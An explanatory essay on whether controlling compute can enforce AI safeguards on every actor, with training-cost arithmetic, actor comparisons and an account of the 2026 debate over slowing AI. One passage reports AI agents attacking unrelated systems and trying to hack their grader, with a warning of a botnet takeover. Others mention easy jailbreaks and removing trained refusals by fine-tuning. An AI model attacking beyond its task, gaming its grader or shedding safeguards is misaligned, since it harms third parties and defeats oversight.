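# Can control of computing power enforce AI safeguards on well-meaning and malicious actors alike?

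## Compute, AI models and the actors a safeguard must reach

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity to do arithmetic on chips. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) buy or rent huge amounts of it, first to produce a model and then to run that model for users. Governments can use this dependence to influence who builds AI and how, by tracking chips, subsidising them, withholding them or attaching conditions to them. This practice, called compute governance, is already in use. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) describes two examples. The Biden administration restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and the European Union's AI Act adds duties for models that took more than a set amount of compute to produce.

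A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent an AI system from causing serious harm. Most safeguards today work only on developers who adopt them willingly or whose government can compel them. They don't reach a terrorist group that ignores safety pledges or a foreign defence ministry outside the regulator's jurisdiction. Controlling compute seems to offer a way around this problem, because compute comes from physical chips that few firms can make. Whoever controls the chips might be able to impose a limit on everyone who needs them, whatever their intentions. Whether this works depends on how much compute dangerous AI requires, who can get that compute, and how much harm people can do without it.

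### What goes into a model

An AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, identify data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to making a model. Data are the examples the model learns from, mostly text and images from the internet. Algorithms are the procedures that determine the model's structure and how it learns. Compute runs those procedures on the data. Making a model also takes skilled people, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides their work into engineering (writing the code, setting up the machines, monitoring the training) and research.

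To some extent, one input to AI development can substitute for another. The researchers who invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had roughly the same data and compute as their predecessors but a better idea. By contrast, *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, notes that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had received, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers blame weaker algorithms. The number of chips an actor owns is therefore only a rough guide to what it can build.

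Training is the computation that produces a model. Chips run an example through the model, measure how far the output is from the right one, and slightly adjust billions of internal numbers to shrink the error. They repeat this over trillions of fragments of text. Once training ends, these numbers, called weights, are for practical purposes the model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training. Pretraining gives the model a general ability to predict text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. A model therefore learns much of its good conduct late in training, after it has acquired other abilities.

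Inference is the computation that runs the finished model. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), and inference takes about two. A model with 500 billion weights, all used for every token, therefore needs about 10^15 operations to produce a 1,000-token answer, which a single high-end chip can perform in a few seconds. If training took 10^26 operations, it used as much computation as the model's first 100 billion answers of this length.

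Popular models do produce answers on that scale. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving its roughly one billion users and R&D. Even within R&D, most of the 2024 compute went to experiments, and only a minority to the final training runs.

Making a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is a vast industrial project, but its weights are a file that anyone with access can copy. At one byte per weight, the 500-billion-weight model takes up 500 gigabytes, so it fits on a portable drive and can run on a single server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which has 640 gigabytes of fast memory. The person with the copy needs none of the original data or training compute, and can train the model a little further to change how it behaves, at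 a tiny fraction of the original cost. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open-weight models), while others keep them on guarded servers, from which a thief or a disloyal employee would have to steal them.

### The scale of a training run

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one operation on a chip, and training runs are usually measured by their total number of FLOP. The figure of 10^26 FLOP recurs throughout the policy debate. An American executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report to the government above this level. Heim and colleagues note that no model had yet reached it.

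How much hardware is that? An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. In a real run it spends much of its time waiting for data or for other chips, so 30% utilisation is a fair assumption:

10^26 ÷ (990 × 10^12 × 0.30) ≈ 3.4 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 94 million chip-hours

On 20,000 H100s, that would take about 195 days. A developer could use fewer chips and train for longer, but only up to a point, because hardware and algorithms improve during the run. Epoch AI estimates that the longest run that makes economic sense is about nine months, which implies a minimum of roughly 14,000 H100s.

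Newer chips cut these numbers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile of a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, equates 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors with 278,000 H100s, or about 2.5 each. At that rate, 20,000 GB200s would complete the 10^26 operations in about 77 days. Epoch AI estimates in its database that the whole of Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, now has the computing power of 1,475,000 H100s and draws 1,246 megawatts. By comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. If every chip at Colossus 2 worked on one training run, the 10^26 operations would take less than three days.

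That last figure is an idealisation. A data centre often serves several customers and runs many separate jobs, and Epoch AI computes its H100-equivalents from 8-bit speeds, so the conversion to 16-bit training is approximate. Only a very large error would change the conclusion, though. Epoch AI puts the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents, and a 20,000-chip cluster, which is big enough for a 10^26 run, is about a thousandth of that.

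By late 2026 a run of this size is no longer exceptional. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra. But Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December that most of the Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 each, and often far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports the statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). It covers only "most" of the models, so the largest may well have used more, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*.

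### Five actors

People who argue about AI safeguards often have different actors in mind, and a measure that works well against one can be useless against another. Most cases involve five kinds of actor, which are roles that a company or government can move between.

The careful developer wants to build and sell powerful models without causing a catastrophe, and will pay for testing and security even where no law requires them. At the frontier, such a developer has an enormous amount of compute. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 range from 615,000 H100-equivalents at SpaceXAI to 1.7 million at OpenAI, with Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta in between. These estimates indicate scale and don't imply anything about which of the five are careful. A careful frontier developer is easy to regulate because it has offices, auditors and a reputation to lose. It may even ask for regulation.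 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes compulsory testing, publication of the findings, independent evaluation and security programmes for frontier developers, including Anthropic.

The careless developer means no harm either. It wants the same products and revenue, but it skips a test or ignores a warning because a competitor might release first. Its compute ranges from a frontier fleet down to what a well-funded start-up can rent. Law can reach this developer if it covers the company and the penalty hurts more than the delay. But a law may not cover it. Anthropic's proposal, for example, would apply only to models above 10^25 FLOP from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $190 million, so a start-up could exceed the compute threshold tenfold and still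 fall below both financial thresholds.

A state runs a rival AI programme to gain military and economic strength and, above all, to avoid falling behind. Which state counts as the rival depends on the observer, and for Beijing it is the United States. China's largest sites are much smaller than the American ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 H100-equivalents at a complex in Inner Mongolia, about an eighteenth of Colossus 2, and Epoch AI puts Alibaba's site at Zhangbei at about 130,000. A determined government could pool several such sites. Its own law binds the programme only as far as the government wishes, and foreign law has no force inside its borders. Other states can therefore constrain the programme only through treaties, threats and export controls, which restrict the sale of listed goods to named countries or users.

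Criminal groups want money, while terrorist groups usually want to cause fear or mass death. Nobody publishes estimates of how much compute such groups have. A thousand H100s would be a generous assumption, since they would cost about $32 million, including the data centre, at Colossus 2's capital cost per unit. A group could also rent chips under a false name or break into somebody else's. The law already forbids what these groups are planning, so another prohibition adds little, and stopping them depends on whether the police find them in time.

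The lone individual may be a hobbyist, a fraudster or someone with a grievance and a plan to kill. This person has a gaming computer or, at best, a rented server with eight good chips. The law mostly acts against them after the crime, if investigators can identify them, and the threat of prison does little to deter someone who expects to die.

Applying the earlier arithmetic to each of them shows how far apart they are:

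| Actor | Compute assumed, in H100-equivalents | Time for a 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer at the frontier | 1,000,000 | 4 days |
| Careless developer, mid-sized | 100,000 | 39 days |
| Rival state programme, one site | 81,000 | 48 days |
| Criminal or terrorist group | 1,000 | 11 years |
| Lone individual | 8 | 1,300 years |

The gap between the third and fourth rows is the strongest reason to take compute controls seriously. No group with a thousand chips will train a frontier model of this size from scratch. But the table covers only training. The individual in the bottom row would need 1,300 years to train the model, but could run a copy of the finished weights without that wait, because eight chips are enough for inference. The table also leaves out everyone who has chips for other reasons. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together used less than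 half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Cloud companies, social networks and many smaller owners had the rest, and some of them rent it out.

### Where a safeguard can sit

Suppose the aim is to stop an AI system from helping anyone build a dangerous virus. There are five places to put the safeguard.

During reinforcement learning, a developer can train a safeguard into a model by rewarding the model for refusing harmful requests. This behaviour is stored in the weights, so every copy of the weights includes it, but someone who holds a copy can remove it with further training.

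Safeguards can also be set by company policy. A developer can promise to test each model for biological knowledge and to hold back any that does too well. Kaplan discusses a more ambitious promise, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026. Each company would adopt common limits on the measured strength of its models, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. A company can later drop either kind of promise.

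A legislature can turn the promise into law, enforced by inspectors and fines. Many such laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training FLOP above which a duty or prohibition applies. The EU's additional requirements start at 10^25 FLOP. A law can bind a company that is unwilling to comply, but only if a court has power over that company.

Companies can also control AI use by setting terms of access to their services. A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can check who its customers are, screen their questions about viruses and close their accounts. Cloud companies can do something similar for customers who rent chips in bulk, and Heim and colleagues suggest identity checks for the largest buyers. These measures don't affect a person who runs a copy of the model on a machine at home.

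Finally, a safeguard can be a function built into the chip or its firmware that reports or restricts how the owner uses the chip. Such a function would stay with the chip through every resale and would work the same way for careful and careless companies. It is also the least precise of the five. Engineers can design a chip to count operations or limit its connections to other chips, but it is far harder to design one that distinguishes a question about building a virus from a question about curing one.

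## What it means for a safeguard to apply equally

A function built into a chip would work the same way for every owner, which is much of its appeal. But a safeguard can be equal in one sense and very unequal in another, because "the same for everyone" can refer to the wording of a rule, to what the rule stops people from doing, or to the burden it puts on them.

A speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour sets the same rule for every driver, but it slows only those who respect the law or fear a fine, not a robber in a getaway van. A speed governor, a device that stops the engine from pushing a vehicle past a set speed, holds the robber to 90 as well, unless someone has tampered with it. The governor therefore puts the same constraint on every driver, though the burden still differs. A courier in a city centre who never reaches 90 loses nothing, while a haulier who would otherwise have driven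 900 kilometres at 100 loses an hour.

Photocopiers are a closer parallel to AI models. Central banks print a pattern of tiny rings on many banknotes, and many colour copiers stop when they detect it. They block a counterfeiter and a teacher preparing a lesson about money alike. The safeguard does not need the user's consent, because manufacturers build in the detector before selling the copier. But it does not affect a counterfeiter who uses a printing press instead.

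A safeguard applies equally if it actually constrains every actor, regardless of intent or consent. It may still set different rules for different actors and burden some more than others. Hardly any safeguard fully meets this definition, because there is usually some actor it fails to constrain, so in practice one has to ask which actors those are.

### How today's safeguards measure up

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests applies the same rule to every user, but it mostly constrains honest ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that jailbreaking, or writing prompts that get round a frontier model's refusals, is still fairly easy. A biology student who meets a refusal will probably give up, while someone who badly wants the answer will keep rewording the question or turn to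 an open-weight model.

A company's safety framework, its published promises about tests and limits, applies only to the company that wrote it. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks. That decision did not stop its competitors from training during those six weeks.

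California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, go further. They require large developers within each state's reach to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, or face fines. Both laws apply above a threshold of training compute and place their main duties on companies with high revenue. Legislators treated companies differently to even out the burden, but as a result a small company with a dangerous model escapes most of the duties. Even for the companies they cover, the laws mainly require disclosure, which does much more to expose a reckless training run than to prevent one.

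In a customer check, the provider asks every customer the same questions and turns away those who can't show a plausible identity. A gang with a front company may well pass, and people who run their own copy of a model are never checked.

Export controls are deliberately unequal because they target particular countries. Like the speed governor, they apply whether or not the restrained buyer consents. Some people want both this inequality and common rules. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in January for "guardrails for everyone" but also wanted "good" actors to keep "bad" ones in check and saw no reason to help China's AI industry. The two aims are compatible in principle, but China may disagree. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will reject any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place.

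### The argument for equal application

The case for going beyond these measures has three premises and a conclusion:

1. For the worst harms, one actor can be enough.
2. Actors differ in intent: some are careful, some are careless and a few are malicious.
3. Rules that depend on consent leave out the actors who most need restraining.
4. Therefore, a safeguard against the worst harms must act on something that every actor needs.

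A single actor can cause some harms but not others. One group that releases an engineered virus could start a pandemic, however well everybody else behaves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a case with no malicious actor. In an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar tendencies could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Economic disruption, which he also lists among the risks, would come from thousands of firms adopting AI at once, so a safeguard that missed a few of them would still work almost as well.

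An actor's intent is a poor guide to the danger it poses. Amodei admits that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If careful developers have accidents too, a safeguard aimed only at malicious actors would miss a large part of the problem. This supports the demand for a constraint that applies regardless of intent. It also makes the task look less hopeless, since companies are much easier to restrain than terrorists. A rival state is not necessarily careless either. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, describes China's AI regulations, which require models to be registered and tested, as the most extensive and detailed in the world.

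The premise about consent holds for pledges but not for statutes, which also bind the unwilling. The law does reach the few firms that hold the strongest models. In June, the US government's intervention took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, believe that Washington could already make American developers slow down with almost no further preparation, for example by ordering them to spend all their compute on serving customers, which would leave none for training. So the premise is right about criminals and foreign governments but wrong about the companies at the frontier. How long this remains reassuring depends on how soon others can build or copy those companies' models.

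The conclusion claims too much when it says "must", because a safeguard that misses some actors can still prevent a great deal of harm. How much it prevents depends on where the risk lies, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that six developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98^6 ≈ 11.4%

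If a safeguard cuts the risk from five of the six developers to 0.2% each and misses the sixth, the total falls to 3.0%, a large improvement. But if the five were already careful, at 0.5% each, and the sixth is reckless, at 10%, the total starts at 12.2%. Making the five ten times safer then lowers it only to 10.2%.

Anton Leicht, also of Carnegie, is closer to the pessimistic case. He warns in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that if even one major developer defects from an agreed slowdown, "we still face almost as much risk". That seems right if the defector is both reckless and near the frontier, but too strong if the developers are about equally risky or the defector is years behind. The sums also leave out any effect that restraining five developers has on the sixth. A partial safeguard could even make matters worse if it lets the reckless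 developer take the lead.

A safeguard that relies on controlling a resource every actor needs can work only if a government can monitor or withhold that resource and there is no ready substitute for it. Every AI developer needs electricity, for example, but so does everybody else, and no government could ration it finely enough to stop one training run in a city. The resource doesn't have to be an ingredient of AI. Someone who wants to build a virus needs DNA, and a synthesis company that screens its orders may stop that person no matter which AI model gave the instructions.

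### Why no one can simply enforce a rule worldwide

No world regulator can enter a data centre in Nevada or Inner Mongolia against the host government's wishes. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and they can usually leave. Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries with light rules, and an AI developer could similarly move its work abroad by setting up a subsidiary or renting a foreign data centre over the internet, without moving any chips.

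Other fields have partly solved this problem. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere are then more cautious about doing business with those countries. This makes weak controls costly for a country, even though no world government enforces the standards. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt to the development of superintelligence, think a coalition led by the United States and China could similarly bring in nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and by threatening sanctions. The hardest part would still be getting the United States and China to agree.

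Governments and companies both face a collective-action problem, in which every member of a group would be better off if all showed restraint, but each has a reason not to go first. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that if American companies slow down while China does not, the United States may give up an advantage in the most consequential technology of the century. If China restrains its developers but suspects that American ones are continuing in secret, it has a strong reason to break the agreement. Restraint makes sense for either country only if it is confident that the other is restrained too. As an example from industry, Scher and colleagues mention Elon Musk, who has indicated that he is in the AI race because it would happen even without him.

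Much turns on what each side wants most. If both would rather slow down together than win, and race only out of fear, then good information about the other's conduct may be enough to hold them back. If each would most like to race ahead while the other keeps its word, information alone won't do, and cheating must also carry a penalty. Wagman prepares for this harsher case by proposing to make cheating both detectable and costly. Let *p* be the chance of catching a cheat, *C* the penalty, and *G* the gain from cheating undetected. Cheating then fails to pay when

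*p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

If the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty has to exceed the gain to deter cheating. If the chance is one in five, the penalty has to exceed four times the gain. It is hard to think of a penalty that large when the gain is lasting military superiority, so enforcement depends almost entirely on detecting cheating early enough to deny the cheater that superiority.

Opinions differ on how good detection could be. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding an unapproved training run from inspectors to taking off from a runway unseen by air-traffic control. Leicht's co-author, Scott Singer, calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it isn't yet clear what is technically possible. The analogy may hold for a known data centre with inspectors inside, but it offers little evidence about data centres that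 inspectors don't know exist.

Wagman would also have the two governments agree in advance on warning signs instead of a permanent speed limit. The signs could include AI systems doing a growing share of AI research by themselves, or an unusual jump in a developer's use of compute. When they appeared, specified kinds of development would slow or stop. Each side would give up less when it signed, but would still have to trust or check the other's reading of the signs.

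### The 2026 debate over slowing down

All these difficulties came up in 2026, when the heads of the leading AI companies began asking for limits on their own industry. The requests had begun with their staff in July, when 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked the US government for tools to slow AI development if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

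Amodei's first essay followed on 12 September. It gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI (recursive self-improvement), and the incident with the swarm of agents had shown how badly things could go. It proposes three steps, each involving more actors than the last. First, each frontier company would give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. This was the only step Anthropic could take on its own, and Amodei committed the company to it at once. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

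Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay's direction within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and suggested that a refusal would expose the call for a slowdown as a bid for favourable regulation. This was a reasonable test of sincerity but a poor plan, because a company that slows alone bears the full burden and leaves its rivals free to take its customers. Slowing together is also difficult, because competition law limits what rivals may agree to. Leicht thinks the government would have to remove such barriers and write the industry's consensus into law so that no company could defect. But he notes that Trump had shown no interest. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as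 "fearmongering", though Singer suspects that Beijing's position may change if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

Others objected to who was proposing the slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial pressure drives a race to the bottom, but asks why the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Holding every company to the same pace preserves their ranking, so the leader sacrifices less than the others.

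On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Two months later, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Amodei (2026) returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. It sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Lifland and colleagues had suggested a similar rule with a longer delay, perhaps nine months after a model finishes training.

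VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei's reason for turning to legislation: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Anthropic's own conduct lends this some support. Parekh reports that the company already observes a version of the speed limit internally, but with a wait of only 14 days. A company may well accept 60 or 90 days if its competitors have to wait as long, but hesitate to do so alone. However, "universal" here can only mean every company within reach of American law, so the rule would not bind a laboratory in Shanghai.

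On the same day, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman published a memo supporting shared limits much like those their chief scientist, Pachocki, had proposed, this time on how far AI may outstrip human intelligence. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and the makers of small custom models can't. Legislators could address much of this complaint about unequal burden by exempting small developers, as California and New York largely do. But VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that anybody can download and alter. Each exemption that makes the burden fairer therefore also leaves more models outside the safeguard.

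Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's view that a federal law should be a floor which states may exceed, but considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a law that brought every developer up to Anthropic's standards would apply equally and still fail. In any case, the law may take some time. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that they could push a bill through, though the White House might not welcome it.

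The most common objection concerns China. Amodei conceded in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, since Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed more. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that a pause by the United States alone "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A US–Chinese agreement without worldwide enforcement would last longer, probably a couple of years, until the next closest actor caught up.

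A six-month lead is too short to provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for before models reach critical levels of capability. If each 60- to 90-day wait delayed American progress by its full length, two or three of them would use up the lead. It would probably last longer than that, because developers would get other work done while they waited, and because China's speed depends partly on America's. Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models whose outputs they could train on and worse algorithms to steal. *America First*, an essay on the same question, goes further and raises the possibility that the United States could slow down alone, given that coordination is needed only if China would otherwise overtake it. Neither argument shows that the lead is longer than six months, only that it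 might shrink more slowly than the length of the waits implies.

Amodei answers that America has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei asks Congress to pass three bills for this purpose, including the AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which both concern AI chip exports. He relies on the law for American developers and falls back on hardware controls for developers the law can't reach.

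## The argument that compute is the most governable input

Amodei's reliance on hardware controls rests on an argument that Sastry and colleagues set out in February 2024. They argue that the most capable models need huge amounts of compute, and that governments can control compute more easily than any other input.

Developers' spending is evidence for the first part. Over 13 years, the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million, doubling about every six months. The amount of computation a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more, so most of the growth came from developers spending more. They had good reason to, because researchers have found scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting text shrink along a fairly smooth curve as its size, data and training compute grow. The curve doesn't reliably predict which practical skills will appear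 or when, so compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do.

Sastry and colleagues think that regulating only the finished product, as governments do in most industries, would fail against the gravest risks. Someone can run a stolen or downloaded copy of a model on too few chips for anyone to notice. And if a model designs a dangerous virus even once, the design can spread without the model. They conclude that governments must also regulate development, and that tracking compute is the most practical way to do it.

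### Four properties and three capacities

Sastry and colleagues base the second part of their argument on four properties of compute.

Detectability means an outsider can find out who is using the resource on a large scale. A standard Nvidia server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. It also needs a large building, a grid connection and permits.

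Excludability means whoever holds a resource can keep others from using it. The owner of a chip can do this by unplugging it. Hackers may steal time on the chip, but an owner who discovers the intrusion can remove them. A chip also has a fixed capacity, so one user's job leaves less for everyone else, whereas a million people can use the same algorithm at once.

Quantifiability means that people can measure the resource. An inspector can count the chips in a cluster, look up their speed and memory, and work out how long a training run of a given size would take.

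Supply-chain concentration means that only a few companies can make the resource and newcomers can't quickly replace them, so a government needs the cooperation of only a handful of firms.

These properties give governments three capacities. The first is visibility, which means knowing who is building what. For example, cloud companies could report customers who train very large models, or a public agency could keep a registry of AI chips. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, manufacturers already mark these chips with unique numbers that are hard to remove. A registry would mainly have to record each change of owner.

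Allocation means influencing who gets compute. A government can subsidise chips for some researchers and withhold them from others. More ambitiously, it could buy a large reserve of compute and adjust the overall pace of AI development by releasing it or holding it back.

Enforcement is the ability to respond when someone breaks a rule. A cloud company can cut off a customer who refuses an audit. Engineers might also design chips that stop working when a licence expires, but Sastry and colleagues call such technical enforcement "highly speculative".

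### How the other inputs compare

Sastry and colleagues rate the other inputs, and the trained model itself, on the same four properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
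| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, and several of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by four of the 19, including Heim and Anderljung, calls the suspicion of bias towards AI developers "healthy". But the reasons for the ratings are fairly easy to check.

Data is hard to govern because anyone can copy it, and much of it is on the open internet. A company can keep its own datasets private, and an inspector who has a dataset can measure its size, but neither helps much in finding out who else has one.

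Access to an algorithm can be restricted only while the algorithm remains secret. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Restrictions on information may also hinder law-abiding researchers without stopping criminals or foreign rivals.

Skilled people are easier to find, and a government can refuse them visas. But in a free society it has little control over whom they work with or what they think about, and citation counts are a poor measure of what they could build. Researchers can still impose limits themselves, as when Google gave up a military contract, Project Maven, after its employees protested.

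Weights are highly concentrated because few companies can produce a frontier model. A company can also decide who uses its weights as long as they stay on guarded servers. After a single leak, the weights are no longer concentrated and the company can no longer control who uses them.

The table leaves out electricity, which would do surprisingly well because utilities meter it and can cut it off, and a large data centre's demand is conspicuous. But its supply is not concentrated, since every country has its own power stations and a developer can install gas turbines on site. Electricity is also far less specific to AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's global draw at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's and a small fraction of the world's supply. Power records can therefore lead inspectors to a data centre, but a government would want to control the chips inside rather than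 the electricity.

### From lithography machines to data centres

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines for the finest patterns. ASML, a Dutch company, was the only supplier of these machines when Sastry and colleagues wrote. The machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts believe that chipmakers could produce high-end chips without them, though significantly less efficiently, a possibility that matters for Chinese production.

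The next step is fabrication, where Taiwan's TSMC makes chips that other companies design. Its share of this market reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Two years earlier it was 62%, as Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Leads Foundry Market with 62% Share in Q2* reported. Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) gives Samsung 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. These figures cover all kinds of chips, including cheap ones. TSMC's share of advanced chips has been larger, at about 90% in 2020 according to Sastry and colleagues.

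TSMC faces some new competition. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation, to market before TSMC did. But these were laptop and phone processors, and large AI chips are much harder to make in bulk. For now, advanced capacity is scarce. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) names continued supply constraints for AI processors as one reason for the industry's record revenue. The shortage makes export controls cheaper for TSMC to obey, because it can sell the same capacity to someone else. It also strengthens TSMC's position. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, describes the company as increasingly open about its bargaining power.

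Chip design has become less concentrated. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at over 90%. Epoch AI now estimates that Nvidia's chips provide a little over 60% of all AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's chips most of the rest. The two figures measure different things, because only the second includes custom chips such as Google's TPUs, but those chips have become important. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, largely because of its TPUs. This shift matters less to a government seeking control than it seems to, because Nvidia, Google and Amazon all depend on TSMC to make their chips.

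Most finished chips go into data centres owned by a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Heim, a lead author of the 2024 paper, sees cloud companies as another choke point. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, he says a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while a chip that has left the country is much harder to control.

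A choke point does little to constrain the government that controls it, though it constrains everyone downstream. The main chip designers and the five large data-centre owners are all American. The Asterisk essay argues that Washington could therefore act almost unilaterally, and predicts that Taiwan and the Netherlands would cooperate. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) quotes a French government commission's complaint that Biden's executive order on AI contributed to "reinforcing American dominance" by slowing foreign development.

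### Finding and counting compute in late 2026

The largest sites have become much easier to detect. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described AI supercomputers that used dozens of megawatts. By November 2026, the computing hardware at Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, could draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

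Epoch AI finds these data centers through satellite images, permits and company announcements, and often estimates their power from the visible cooling equipment. It expects these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Colossus 2, Epoch AI (2026) also used reported power requests and a SpaceX stock-market filing, which are kinds of evidence a secretive government would not publish.

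Epoch AI mainly tracks data centres planned to reach about 100 megawatts, and warns that smaller ones are harder to find. Colossus 2 provides about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents from 946 megawatts of computing hardware. At that ratio, 20,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run, would need only 13 megawatts. A run that would have been the largest in history in early 2024 would now fit in a building that an outside observer could easily overlook. Outside observers can therefore still detect developers training at the frontier, but are much less able to detect someone repeating a frontier run from two or three years ago.

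Even a conspicuous building doesn't reveal who is using it. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, for instance, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user.

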